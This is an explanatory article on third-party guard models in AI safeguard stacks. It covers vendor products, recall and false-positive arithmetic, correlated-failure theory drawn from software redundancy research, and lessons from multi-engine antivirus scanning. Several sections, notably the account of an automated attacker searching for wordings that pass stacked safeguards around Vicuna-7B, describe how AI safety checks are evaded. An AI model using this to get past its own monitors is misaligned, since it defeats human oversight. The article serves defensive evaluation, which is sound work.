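# Third-Party Guardrail Models and Vendor Diversity in AI Safeguard Stacks

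## What guard models are and why deployers combine them

A guard model, or guard, is an AI model used only to judge whether content breaks a safety policy. Companies that deploy chatbots and other AI products (deployers) use guards to screen what users send to the main model and what it sends back. Some vendors let anyone download their guards, while others run them on their own servers and offer access. Deployers can therefore combine guards from two or more vendors in one safeguard stack, a practice called vendor diversity, expecting one guard to catch what another misses. How much this improves protection depends on whether guards from different vendors miss different content.

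Suppose a user asks a shop's customer-service assistant for a funny story about two quarrelling neighbours. The application first sends the message to an input guard, which returns "safe". The main model then writes a story in which one neighbour threatens to burn down the other's house because of the other's religion. The application sends the request and the story to an output guard, which returns "unsafe" with a code for hate. The application then shows the user a short refusal instead of the story. If the user had instead asked the assistant to find a stranger's home address from their phone number, the input guard should have flagged the message before it reached the main model.

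An input check that blocks a request early saves the cost of running the main model, while an output check catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Some products screen only one side, and a single guard can score the request and the reply in one call. Output checks can delay replies, because the application may have to hold back the reply until the guard has finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts this among the main weaknesses of earlier guards. Alibaba's Qwen Team, which published the report, also released versions that check a reply piece by piece as the main model produces it.

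A guard only returns a verdict, which the application must then act on by refusing, sending the item to a human reviewer or just logging it. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* recommends treating scores as signals for the application's own policy, and warns that an appropriate refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

### The products on offer

Open guards are models that a deployer can download and run on its own machines. Many are fixed-category guards, which apply a harm taxonomy (a list of harm categories) that the vendor trained into them. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a typical case, outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories violated. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists the categories, which run from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of a code interpreter and come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.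 Llama Guard 4 takes images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents Meta's separate classifier for attempts to trick the main model into dropping its rules.

Other fixed-category guards return somewhat different outputs. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, because deployers with different policies disagree about where to draw the line. Each deployer can choose to pass or block controversial items. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes a family with separate models for text and images. IBM's Granite Guardian checks for harm and for other faults, such as answers that the source documents do not support.

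A policy-following guard takes a policy written by the deployer each time it runs, along with the content to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game, a category no general taxonomy would contain. According to the same announcement, a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer edits the policy text, and the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a smaller guard on the same principle, which takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score instead of written reasoning.

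The newest models closely resemble Shieldstral. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a hosted general-purpose "decision model". Willison (2026) describes it in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* as a language model that takes text and returns only numbers, such as a confidence that a statement is true. A month later Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced an open decision model tuned for safety work that can check one item against many policies in a single pass.

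Whether a guard is fixed-category or policy-following depends partly on how the deployer uses it. IBM lets users of Granite Guardian add their own criteria to the built-in ones, and Artificial Analysis ran both Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma with a policy it wrote itself.

Hosted safety services are guards that a vendor runs on its own servers. The deployer sends content and gets back verdicts or scores, but sees little of how the vendor produced them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and covers 13 categories. Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft now presents under the heading Foundry Safety, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has six content filters, for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a deployer can call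 these filters without using any model that Amazon hosts, so they can be used with another company's model.

OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o, as it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as a mix of de-identified real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples. Amazon offers an older Classic tier and a newer Standard tier, which launched with support for up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

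The table lists the versions current in late 2026. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

| Guard | Kind | Current version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Open, fixed-category | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Meta, NVIDIA |
| ShieldGemma (Google DeepMind) | Open, fixed-category | ShieldGemma 1 for text (2B, 9B, 27B); ShieldGemma 2 for images (4B) | Google DeepMind |
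| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Open, fixed-category | The original WildGuard | Artificial Analysis |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Open, fixed-category, accepts custom criteria | Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B | IBM, Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Open, fixed-category | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B to 8B | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Open, policy-following | 20B and 120B, October 2025 | OpenAI |
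| Shieldstral (Mistral AI) | Open, policy-following | Shieldstral 1.0, 3B, August 2026 | Mistral AI |
| Moderation endpoint (OpenAI) | Hosted | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | OpenAI |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Hosted | No public model version; part of Foundry Safety | Microsoft |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | Hosted | Classic and Standard tiers | AWS |

### How to measure a guard, and a pair of guards

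A guard might screen 1,000 messages, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and flag 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it flags, is 90%. The other 10 harmful messages are misses. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Some benchmarks instead report specificity, the share of harmless messages the guard lets through, which is 95% here. Many also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 90 out of 135, or 67%, so F1 is about 0.77.

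Many guards produce a score, and the deployer picks the threshold above which content is flagged. OpenAI's guide shows a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A threshold of 0.5 flags the frame only for violence, while a threshold of 0.3 also flags it for graphic violence. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so the guard in the example might catch 95 harmful messages instead of 90 while its false alarms double from 45 to 90. The better threshold depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat app can tolerate a few misses to avoid interrupting harmless conversations, and that a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms.

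Recall also depends on what counts as harmful, which varies widely between taxonomies. Microsoft's has four categories. Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, one of NVIDIA's guards, has 23, including copyright and unauthorised advice.

Most vendors make a guard by taking an existing general language model, called the base model, and training it further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Meta made Llama Guard 3 this way from the 8-billion-parameter version of its general model Llama 3.1, according to *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. IBM paid people to label part of Granite Guardian's data, but a vendor can also have another AI model label the examples, and that model's verdicts are called teacher labels. If the teacher labels 50,000 messages and wrongly marks 500 harmful ones as safe, the new guard learns those 500 errors as if they were correct.

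A stack of two guards needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Under the either-flags rule, the application blocks an item when at least one guard flags it. Suppose guard A flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages and guard B flags 5 of the 10 that A missed. The stack then catches 95, and the 5 that both guards passed are joint misses. The stack can also raise more false alarms than either guard alone. If each guard flags 45 of the 900 harmless messages, the stack blocks between 45 (when both flag the same ones) and 90 (when they never overlap). But a deployer willing to accept more false alarms could instead use guard A alone and lower its threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets the stack and the single guard to flag the same share of harmless items, which is called a matched false-positive budget.

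Some pairs of guards work in sequence instead. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers over the content in its own products and passes only what they flag to a slower reasoning model. The second model can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the classifiers missed, because that content never reaches it. The argument for adding a second vendor to raise recall therefore applies to the either-flags rule, not to this arrangement.

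### The case for mixing vendors

The main argument for combining guard models is that one can catch harmful requests that another misses. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, the second will miss only 10% of the requests that get past the first, so 1 in 100 harmful requests will get past both. A third guard of the same quality, with misses unrelated to those of the first two, would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. Deployers can make this improvement with existing guards, and software such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which puts many vendors' guards behind one interface, makes adding them fairly easy.

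A second guard from a different vendor is expected to make mistakes unrelated to the first guard's, because the vendors have different staff, data and models. This extends defence in depth, the security principle of placing several layers of protection between an attacker and a harmful result. OpenAI cites the principle for its own systems, where it trains the main model to respond safely and also puts classifiers around it.

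The multiplication is valid only under that condition. If the second guard misses half of what got past the first, 5 harmful requests in 100 get through instead of 1. If it misses exactly the same requests as the first, 10 get through and the second guard adds only cost and false alarms. The second guard's value therefore depends on its miss rate on the requests the first guard missed. A correlation between the two sets of misses can express this, but it can't be worked out from each guard's own benchmark score.

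Deployers have two further motives that do not depend on the multiplication. One is to cover different harms. OpenAI's taxonomy includes advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting, which falls outside Microsoft's four categories unless the deployer adds a custom one. OpenAI's general moderation model checks for sexual content involving minors in text but not in images, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate image classifier for that harm. Language coverage also differs. Microsoft trained and tested its models in eight languages, including Japanese and Chinese, while the eight that Meta lists for Llama Guard 3 include Hindi and Thai. A second guard that fills such a gap is useful even if it is mediocre elsewhere.

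Deployers also combine guards to protect against losing a supplier. A hosted service can change, fail or close. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, so they may need to retune their thresholds. It also tells them that a moderation call can return an error instead of scores. A deployer with a second guard still has a verdict when a call fails, especially if that guard is an open model running on the deployer's own machines.

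### Why different brands could still fail alike

Guard models from different vendors may share a base model or a source of training labels. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 are both built on Llama 3.1, so both could miss a kind of message that Llama 3.1 handles badly. Two vendors that use labels from the same teacher model could also train the same errors into their guards.

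Shared taxonomies could have a similar effect. If two vendors adopt the MLCommons list, neither guard will have learned to flag a harm that the list leaves out. Policy-following guards avoid this only if their policies differ. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer who pastes one into two guards gives both the same omissions.

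Some inputs may be hard for any guard, regardless of vendor. Mistral AI notes that whether a text is acceptable can depend on the product. For example, a tool for security researchers may need to allow text that a mental-health service should block. A guard that receives only the text, with no information about the user or product, can't tell which standard applies, and neither can a second guard given the same text. Messages in languages with little training data could also cause trouble across vendors, because the shortage affects all of them.

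Finally, two products may run on the same infrastructure. The *May 2026* (2026) release notes for UiPath's automation software describe a harmful-content guardrail that runs on Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft uses the same service for the content filter inside Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. If a deployer switched on UiPath's guardrail around a model in Azure OpenAI, the two filters would quite possibly miss the same content and go down in the same outage.

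## What probability theory says about two guards failing together

The share of harmful items that gets past two guards depends on three numbers: each guard's own miss rate, p1 and p2, and the failure correlation φ between their misses. φ is 0 when the misses are unrelated, and it reaches 1 when both guards miss exactly the same items. For two guards that judge the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the relation as

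joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for overlap. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. For each guard, a harmful item scores 1 if the guard misses it and 0 if the guard catches it. The joint miss rate is the average product of the two guards' scores. The correlation is that average minus p1·p2, divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)) for a guard with miss rate p.

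Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful items and the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.43. Together they miss 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second guard therefore misses 49% of the harmful items that get past the first. A φ of 0.43 is realistic for a related task, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that median for pairs of AI judges reviewing actions proposed by AI agents.

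Yang also converts joint miss rates into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would give the joint miss rate actually observed:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For two guards, the geometric mean is the square root of p1·p2. In the example it is 10%, so the result is ln 0.049 / ln 0.10, or about 1.3. The deployer's two guards therefore give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. Two guards with unrelated misses would score 2, and two that tend to miss different items would score higher.

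The lowest possible score is 1 only if the guards have equal miss rates. Suppose guard A misses 5% of harmful items, guard B misses 20%, and B misses everything A misses. B then adds nothing, and the joint miss rate is 5%, the same as A's. But the geometric mean of the two guards' miss rates is 10%, so the pair scores ln 0.05 / ln 0.10, which is again 1.3. Yang therefore reports each score beside its floor under perfect coupling, calculated by replacing the joint miss rate in the formula with the smaller of the two guards' miss rates. Unequal miss rates also limit φ. For this pair it can't exceed 0.46, so a φ of 0.46 here means the overlap is complete.

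### Why separately built guards would miss the same inputs

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades before guard models existed. Some aircraft and railway systems run two or more programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, in the hope that the teams' mistakes will differ. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate development does not make failures independent.

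They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the job. Every input has a difficulty, which is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If an input has difficulty θ, two separately drawn programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is again the multiplication result. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so two programs will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their programmers never met and shared no code or tools.

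The same arithmetic applies to guards. Suppose 80% of harmful inputs are easy and each guard misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each guard misses 42% of those. Each guard's overall miss rate is then 10%. Suppose also that the two guards' misses are independent within each group. Both guards miss 0.04% of the easy inputs and 17.6% of the hard ones, for a joint miss rate of 3.6% and a φ of 0.28. The correlation arises because a miss by the first guard is evidence that the input was hard. Of the inputs the first guard misses, 84% are hard, and the second guard misses 42% of those. A third guard of the same quality would lower the joint miss rate to 1.5%, not the 0.1% given by multiplying the three overall miss rates, because nearly all the inputs that get past the first two guards are hard.

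Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a case where five programs vote and the majority wins. They had to assume a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, because nobody had measured one. Under that assumption, voting made failure about a hundred times rarer than with one program. If the programs had failed independently, failure would have been more than a hundred thousand times rarer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six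 programs never failed, and the worst failed in under 1% of cases, but two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about 126, worked back from their test statistic.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding. Others missed one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Programs from the two universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The researchers said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs.

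Redundancy still helped in a follow-up analysis of the same 27 programs, which put them in groups of three and let the majority decide (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). On average the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. The average over many possible pairs of guards is therefore a weak guide to the pair a deployer actually uses.

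### Doing better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how much the two patterns rise and fall together. A covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

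Suppose half of a deployer's harmful inputs are threats and half are fraud. Guard A misses 18% of the threats and 2% of the fraud, and guard B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are unrelated within each category, both guards miss 0.36% of the inputs, compared with the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Under the same assumption, two guards that both had A's miss rates would jointly miss 1.6%.

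Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But they also argued that different methods will rarely share exactly the same pattern of difficulty, so mixing methods should beat using one method twice, even when the covariance is positive. This holds only if each program is as reliable as before. If the second method is much weaker, the pair can be worse than two programs built by the better method, even if the two methods are very different.

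Vendor diversity fits this model only if vendors' methods differ in ways that change which inputs their guards are likely to misclassify. Separate companies don't necessarily differ in this way. Two vendors that fine-tune the same base model on similar labels are closer to Eckhardt and Lee's case, in which two teams draw from the same population.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to computer security. Their example was a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins, under the either-flags rule, where an alarm from either detector counts. They distinguish keeping two systems separate from "tailored diversity", which means choosing the second system to be strong where the first is weak. The two detectors with the best overall scores may not make the best pair.

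They also show that within any category of attack, a pair of guards can't miss more than the better guard does alone. In the example of threats and fraud, the better guard for each category misses 2% of it, so the pair misses at most 2% of all inputs, however much the misses overlap. The overall miss rates of 10% guarantee only that the pair misses no more than 10%. Test results by category are therefore much more useful to a buyer than a single score, provided that the categories match the deployer's traffic.

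An attacker, however, can choose which inputs to send. In the earlier example, 20% of harmful inputs were hard and the joint miss rate was 3.6%. If an attacker learns which inputs are hard and sends only those, 17.6% will get past both guards, nearly five times the earlier rate, even though φ among those inputs is zero because their difficulty doesn't vary. A correlation measured on ordinary traffic may therefore not apply to an attacker's traffic, and even when φ is low, the guards can miss many more inputs together if both miss rates have risen.

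### Three measurements of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse when testing safeguards against attackers. The first is the overlap in reachable goals. To measure it, a tester searches for a wording of each harmful goal that passes guard A, searches separately for a wording that passes guard B, and checks whether the searches succeed on the same goals. The second is the rate of joint misses on shared inputs, where both guards judge the same wording. The third is the attacker's success against the assembled stack, where the search runs against both guards at once. The formula at the start of this section applies only to the second quantity.

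None of these quantities predicts another. Suppose an attacker finds, for each of 100 goals, one wording that passes A and a different wording that passes B. The overlap in reachable goals is then complete, but if each guard flags all the wordings prepared against the other, there are no joint misses on those inputs. An attacker working against both guards might still find a wording that passes both for every goal, or for none. Conversely, two guards may miss the same prompts in a fixed test set while separate searches against them succeed on different goals.

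To measure all three, Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and ran an automated attacker with 100 harmful goals. Only one was a guard model, and the others included filters for unusual text and classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity. The guard alone cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, which left almost no room for the others to reduce it further, so they also tested the other six without it.

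The strongest of those six let 65% of attacks through on its own. The forecast for all six together was 47%, counting only the goals on which the attacker had beaten every safeguard separately. The attacker actually succeeded 57% of the time, so stacking reduced the success rate by 7 percentage points instead of the forecast 17. The researchers also attacked four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

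Some safeguards in the stack changed the prompt or the way the chat model answered, which could explain part of the shortfall. Two guards that only read text wouldn't interfere with each other like this. But the shortfall also appeared with a pair of plain text filters, where the forecast was 65% and the result was 72%. Chance variation between searches probably explains this. The forecast counts a goal only if two separate searches both succeed, while an attacker facing the stack needs just one successful search. A forecast for two guards would have the same bias if it were based on separate attacks against each.

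### Correlated compared with what

The experiment also shows that a high correlation between two safeguards' failures does not necessarily mean they share a weakness. Across the pairs that left out the guard model, the correlation in which goals the attack could reach ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some goals were easier to get out of Vicuna than others. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that baseline.

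*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this point about AI models in general. Earlier studies had found that language models from different companies agree more often than expected, including on wrong answers. The expected rate usually comes from assuming that two models with known accuracies are right or wrong independently on every question. Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of results, one with 72 models answering 14,042 exam questions, and allowed some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than expected.

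The researchers do not conclude that the models are independent. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard if many of the models get it wrong. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the analysis attributed the errors these models shared to question difficulty. The excess reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

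The same problem would arise in a study of guards that were all built from one base model. Inputs that the base model handles badly would look hard for every guard, and researchers would mistake a weakness in the base model for difficulty in the inputs. Including guards built from different base models, or having people rate difficulty separately, would help researchers distinguish the two.

The right baseline depends on what the deployer wants to know. In the example with easy and hard inputs, φ is 0.28 against a baseline that uses only average miss rates, and zero against one that accounts for difficulty. A deployer who wants to know how much harmful content gets through needs the first figure, because 3.6% gets through whatever the cause. To decide whether replacing one vendor would help, the deployer needs to know why both guards miss the same inputs. If those inputs are hard for every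 guard, another vendor's guard will probably miss them too, but if the two guards inherited the same fault, a guard with a different origin may catch what they miss.

### Why the comparison needs equal false alarms

Under the either-flags rule, a second guard cannot increase the number of misses. Even a guard that flagged messages at random would reduce misses, because it would catch some harmful messages by chance. A lower miss rate is therefore poor evidence that a second vendor is worth having, unless the stacks with and without it are compared at the same false-positive rate.

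False alarms follow the same formula as misses, but overlap has the opposite effect. As Yang notes, a harmful item gets through only if every layer misses it, while an alarm from any one layer blocks a harmless item. Correlated misses therefore let more harmful items through, while correlated false alarms reduce the number of harmless items blocked. The ideal second guard would wrongly flag the same harmless messages as the first but miss different harmful ones.

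The table uses the earlier example of two guards that each miss 10% of harmful messages, with a φ of 0.43. Each also flags 5% of harmless messages. The second row shows guard A at the lower threshold described earlier.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A alone | 90% | 5% |
| Guard A alone, lower threshold | 95% | 10% |
| Both guards, false alarms never overlap | 95.1% | 10% |
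| Both guards, false alarms correlated at 0.43 | 95.1% | 7.7% |
| Both guards, identical false alarms | 95.1% | 5% |

If the two guards' false alarms never overlap, the stack does no better than guard A with a lower threshold, so paying for a second guard gains the deployer nothing. If their false alarms are identical, the second guard catches half of the harmful messages that guard A misses, without blocking any more harmless ones. If their false alarms partly overlap and the stack blocks 7.7% of harmless messages, guard A alone would catch roughly 93% of harmful messages at that same block rate, so the stack's advantage is about 2 percentage points. Comparing the stack with guard A at its original threshold would have suggested an advantage of 5 points.

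A tester can also match the false-alarm budgets by raising the thresholds of both guards in the stack so that each flags fewer messages. If each flags 2.5% of harmless messages and these false alarms are unrelated, the stack blocks about 5%, the same as guard A alone. If each guard then misses 15% of harmful messages and φ is still 0.43, the stack catches 92%, compared with guard A's 90%. If each misses 20%, the stack catches only 89%, which is worse than guard A alone. Whether the stack does better depends on how quickly each guard loses recall as its threshold rises, which can't be determined from a benchmark score at one threshold.

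Even a small difference in the false alarm rate affects many messages, because most traffic is harmless. If a service handles a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, moving from guard A alone to the stack that blocks 7.7% of harmless messages would catch about 51 more harmful messages a day and block about 27,000 more harmless ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not compare their stack with a single guard at equal false alarm rates, and that omission can hide a large increase in false alarms. Their full stack let through 2% of attacks and the guard model alone 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The full stack would have left users without an answer to 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 for the guard alone and 8 with no safeguard. Adding up the refusals of the separate safeguards gave an estimate of only 60 for the stack, so false alarms, like misses,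 have to be measured on the assembled system.

The choice of harmless text also affects the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four safeguards so that each blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. At those thresholds, one safeguard left unanswered 26% of the 100 harmless requests, which were written to resemble the harmful ones. Two guards with equal false positive rates on general text may therefore have very different rates on a deployer's own traffic, so the deployer should match their rates on a sample of that traffic.

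## What multi-engine antivirus scanning showed about mixing vendors

Multi-engine scanning checks a file with several vendors' antivirus engines at once. Organisations have done this for about two decades, for the same reason that deployers now combine guards. An antivirus engine is the part of a security product that decides whether a file is malware (software written to do harm). Many engines rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns a vendor extracts from malware it has already seen. The best-known multi-engine service is VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file and see verdicts from more than 70 vendors.

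### How much a second engine added

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian described a system that sent new programs from a university's computers to a central service with ten antivirus engines. They took the idea from the practice of having separate teams write the same program, which Knight and Leveson had tested in the 1980s. To measure the gain, they ran the engines on 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year, using signatures from the day after collection ended.

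The table shows how much malware less than a week old got past every engine in a group, averaged over all possible groups of each size. The last column is the product of the engines' separate miss rates, which would be the group's miss rate if their misses were independent.

| Engines in the group | Malware that all of them missed | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
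| 2 | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.006% |

The second engine brought the largest gain, and each further engine added less. All ten missed about 1 file in 18, compared with 1 in 18,000 if their misses had been independent. Measured in multiplication-equivalent layers, the ten engines were worth about three independent ones, compared with 1.6 if their misses had overlapped completely. These figures are rough because the collection grew by only about 20 files a day, so a week's worth is probably not much more than 140. But the three-month figures show the same pattern, with average misses of 26% for one engine, 12% for two and 3% for ten.

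The choice of vendor mattered at least as much as the number of vendors. Kaspersky's engine alone missed about 21% of the week-old malware, slightly less than the average pair of engines. The best group of three missed 6%, but the worst missed 31%, making it less effective than Kaspersky alone. A weak engine could still help, depending on which engine it was added to. The free engine ClamAV caught less than half of the week-old malware, yet adding it raised Avast's detection by about 25% and Kaspersky's by only 2%.

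Oberheide and colleagues also collected 12 harmless files, such as printer drivers, that at least one engine had wrongly flagged. When a flag from any engine was enough to block a file, the system blocked all 12 and caught 97.7% of the year's malware. When three engines had to agree, it blocked only 2 of the 12 and still caught 95.2%. The counts suggest that an average engine wrongly flagged about two of these files. Requiring three engines to agree therefore produced roughly as many false alarms as using one average engine, which caught only 83% of the malware. This is close to a comparison at equal false-positive rates, and it favors mixing vendors. However, the evidence is thin because it rests on 12 files that the researchers chose because an engine had already wrongly flagged them.

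### Later studies and the files that most engines missed

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), a study from City University London, used malware that was much easier to detect. Its 1,599 samples came from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. The researchers sent each sample to VirusTotal every day for up to 30 days and recorded the verdicts of 32 engines. They dropped the six engines that missed more than a tenth of the samples they received, reasoning that no administrator would buy them. None of the other 26 caught every sample on every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did just over half of the groups of three.

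*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller analysis of the same data, put the average miss rate of a pair of engines at about a tenth of a single engine's. That is a large improvement, but two independent engines that each missed 1% would together miss a hundredth as much as either alone. Some samples were hard for every set of engines, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Even the ten best engines missed the hardest samples at least half the time. Voting also sharply reduced detection. When two engines in a group of three had to agree, the share of groups that caught everything fell from 52% to under 5%.

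In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the work with 922 samples from August 2012 and found smaller gains. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of groups of three caught everything, about half the earlier shares. Some samples got past 31 of the 35 engines the researchers kept, whereas no sample in the first study got past more than 14 on any one day. A deployer who picked engines at random would have needed 32 to be certain of catching everything in the collection.

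"Caught everything" is a strict standard, since even the best engines in the 2012 data missed about 1 check in 20,000 and one missed file was enough for a pair to fail. The share of perfect pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much malware a typical pair lets through. The City University data also contained no harmless files, so they can't show whether a pair would beat a single engine with more sensitive settings.

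In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) looked up VirusTotal's results for 635,478 samples that security researchers had shared since 2020, then simulated adding engines at random. Detection rose steeply at first and flattened after five to seven engines. In a set of 1,500 recent samples, it flattened after three to five.

Difficulty again varied widely between kinds of malware. On average, 77% of engines caught a sample from the dridex family, but only 39% caught one from sload, even though sload was among the most common families in the collection. Engines varied just as much, with nine of 87 averaging above 95% detection across the 20 most common families, while the median was 72%. A deployer who found one of those nine might gain as much as by adding several average engines, but the data can't confirm this because Haq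 and colleagues had no set of files known to be harmless. An engine that flagged almost everything would also have scored above 95%.

### One engine under several brands

Some engines missed the same files because they were largely the same engine. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked 14,423 program files that were new to VirusTotal. Sixty-five engines rescanned the files daily over 396 days, and the study grouped engines whose verdicts on the same file changed at the same times.

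Sixteen engines fell into five groups with closely matching verdicts. Three of the groups were easy to explain. ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, Avast and AVG had merged in 2016, and the security company K7 had two entries on VirusTotal. A fourth group contained two McAfee products and engines from two other companies, Microsoft and Cyren. The largest group contained Bitdefender, G Data, Emsisoft, Ad-Aware, eScan and ESET. Any two of these six gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files.

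G Data, Emsisoft, Ad-Aware and eScan have all licensed Bitdefender's engine. A company that ran Bitdefender, Emsisoft and eScan side by side would have had little more than one detector. It might also have mistaken a shared false alarm for strong confirmation that a file was malicious, because copies of the same engine will raise the same false alarms.

The 98% figure somewhat exaggerates the resemblance, because about half the files set off no engine on the first day, and engines easily agree on files that none of them flags. Of the 65 engines, 49 belonged to no tight group, and 37 still matched no other engine under a much looser criterion. Buyers could get real diversity, but they couldn't identify it from the brand names.

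### Vendors that follow each other's verdicts

Engines can also become more alike because vendors watch what others flag. In 2010 Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, deliberately added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the files Kaspersky had flagged. Over-sensitive detection rules may have caused some of these false alarms, but Kaspersky's verdict probably caused many of them, since the files were harmless.

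Zhu and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in ordinary use by counting how often one engine changed its verdict within a week after another had made the same change. F-Secure, Comodo, AegisLab and Arcabit often followed many of the other engines. Timing alone doesn't prove copying, because VirusTotal passes submitted files to all participating vendors, and two vendors may analyse a file in the same week and independently reach the same conclusion.

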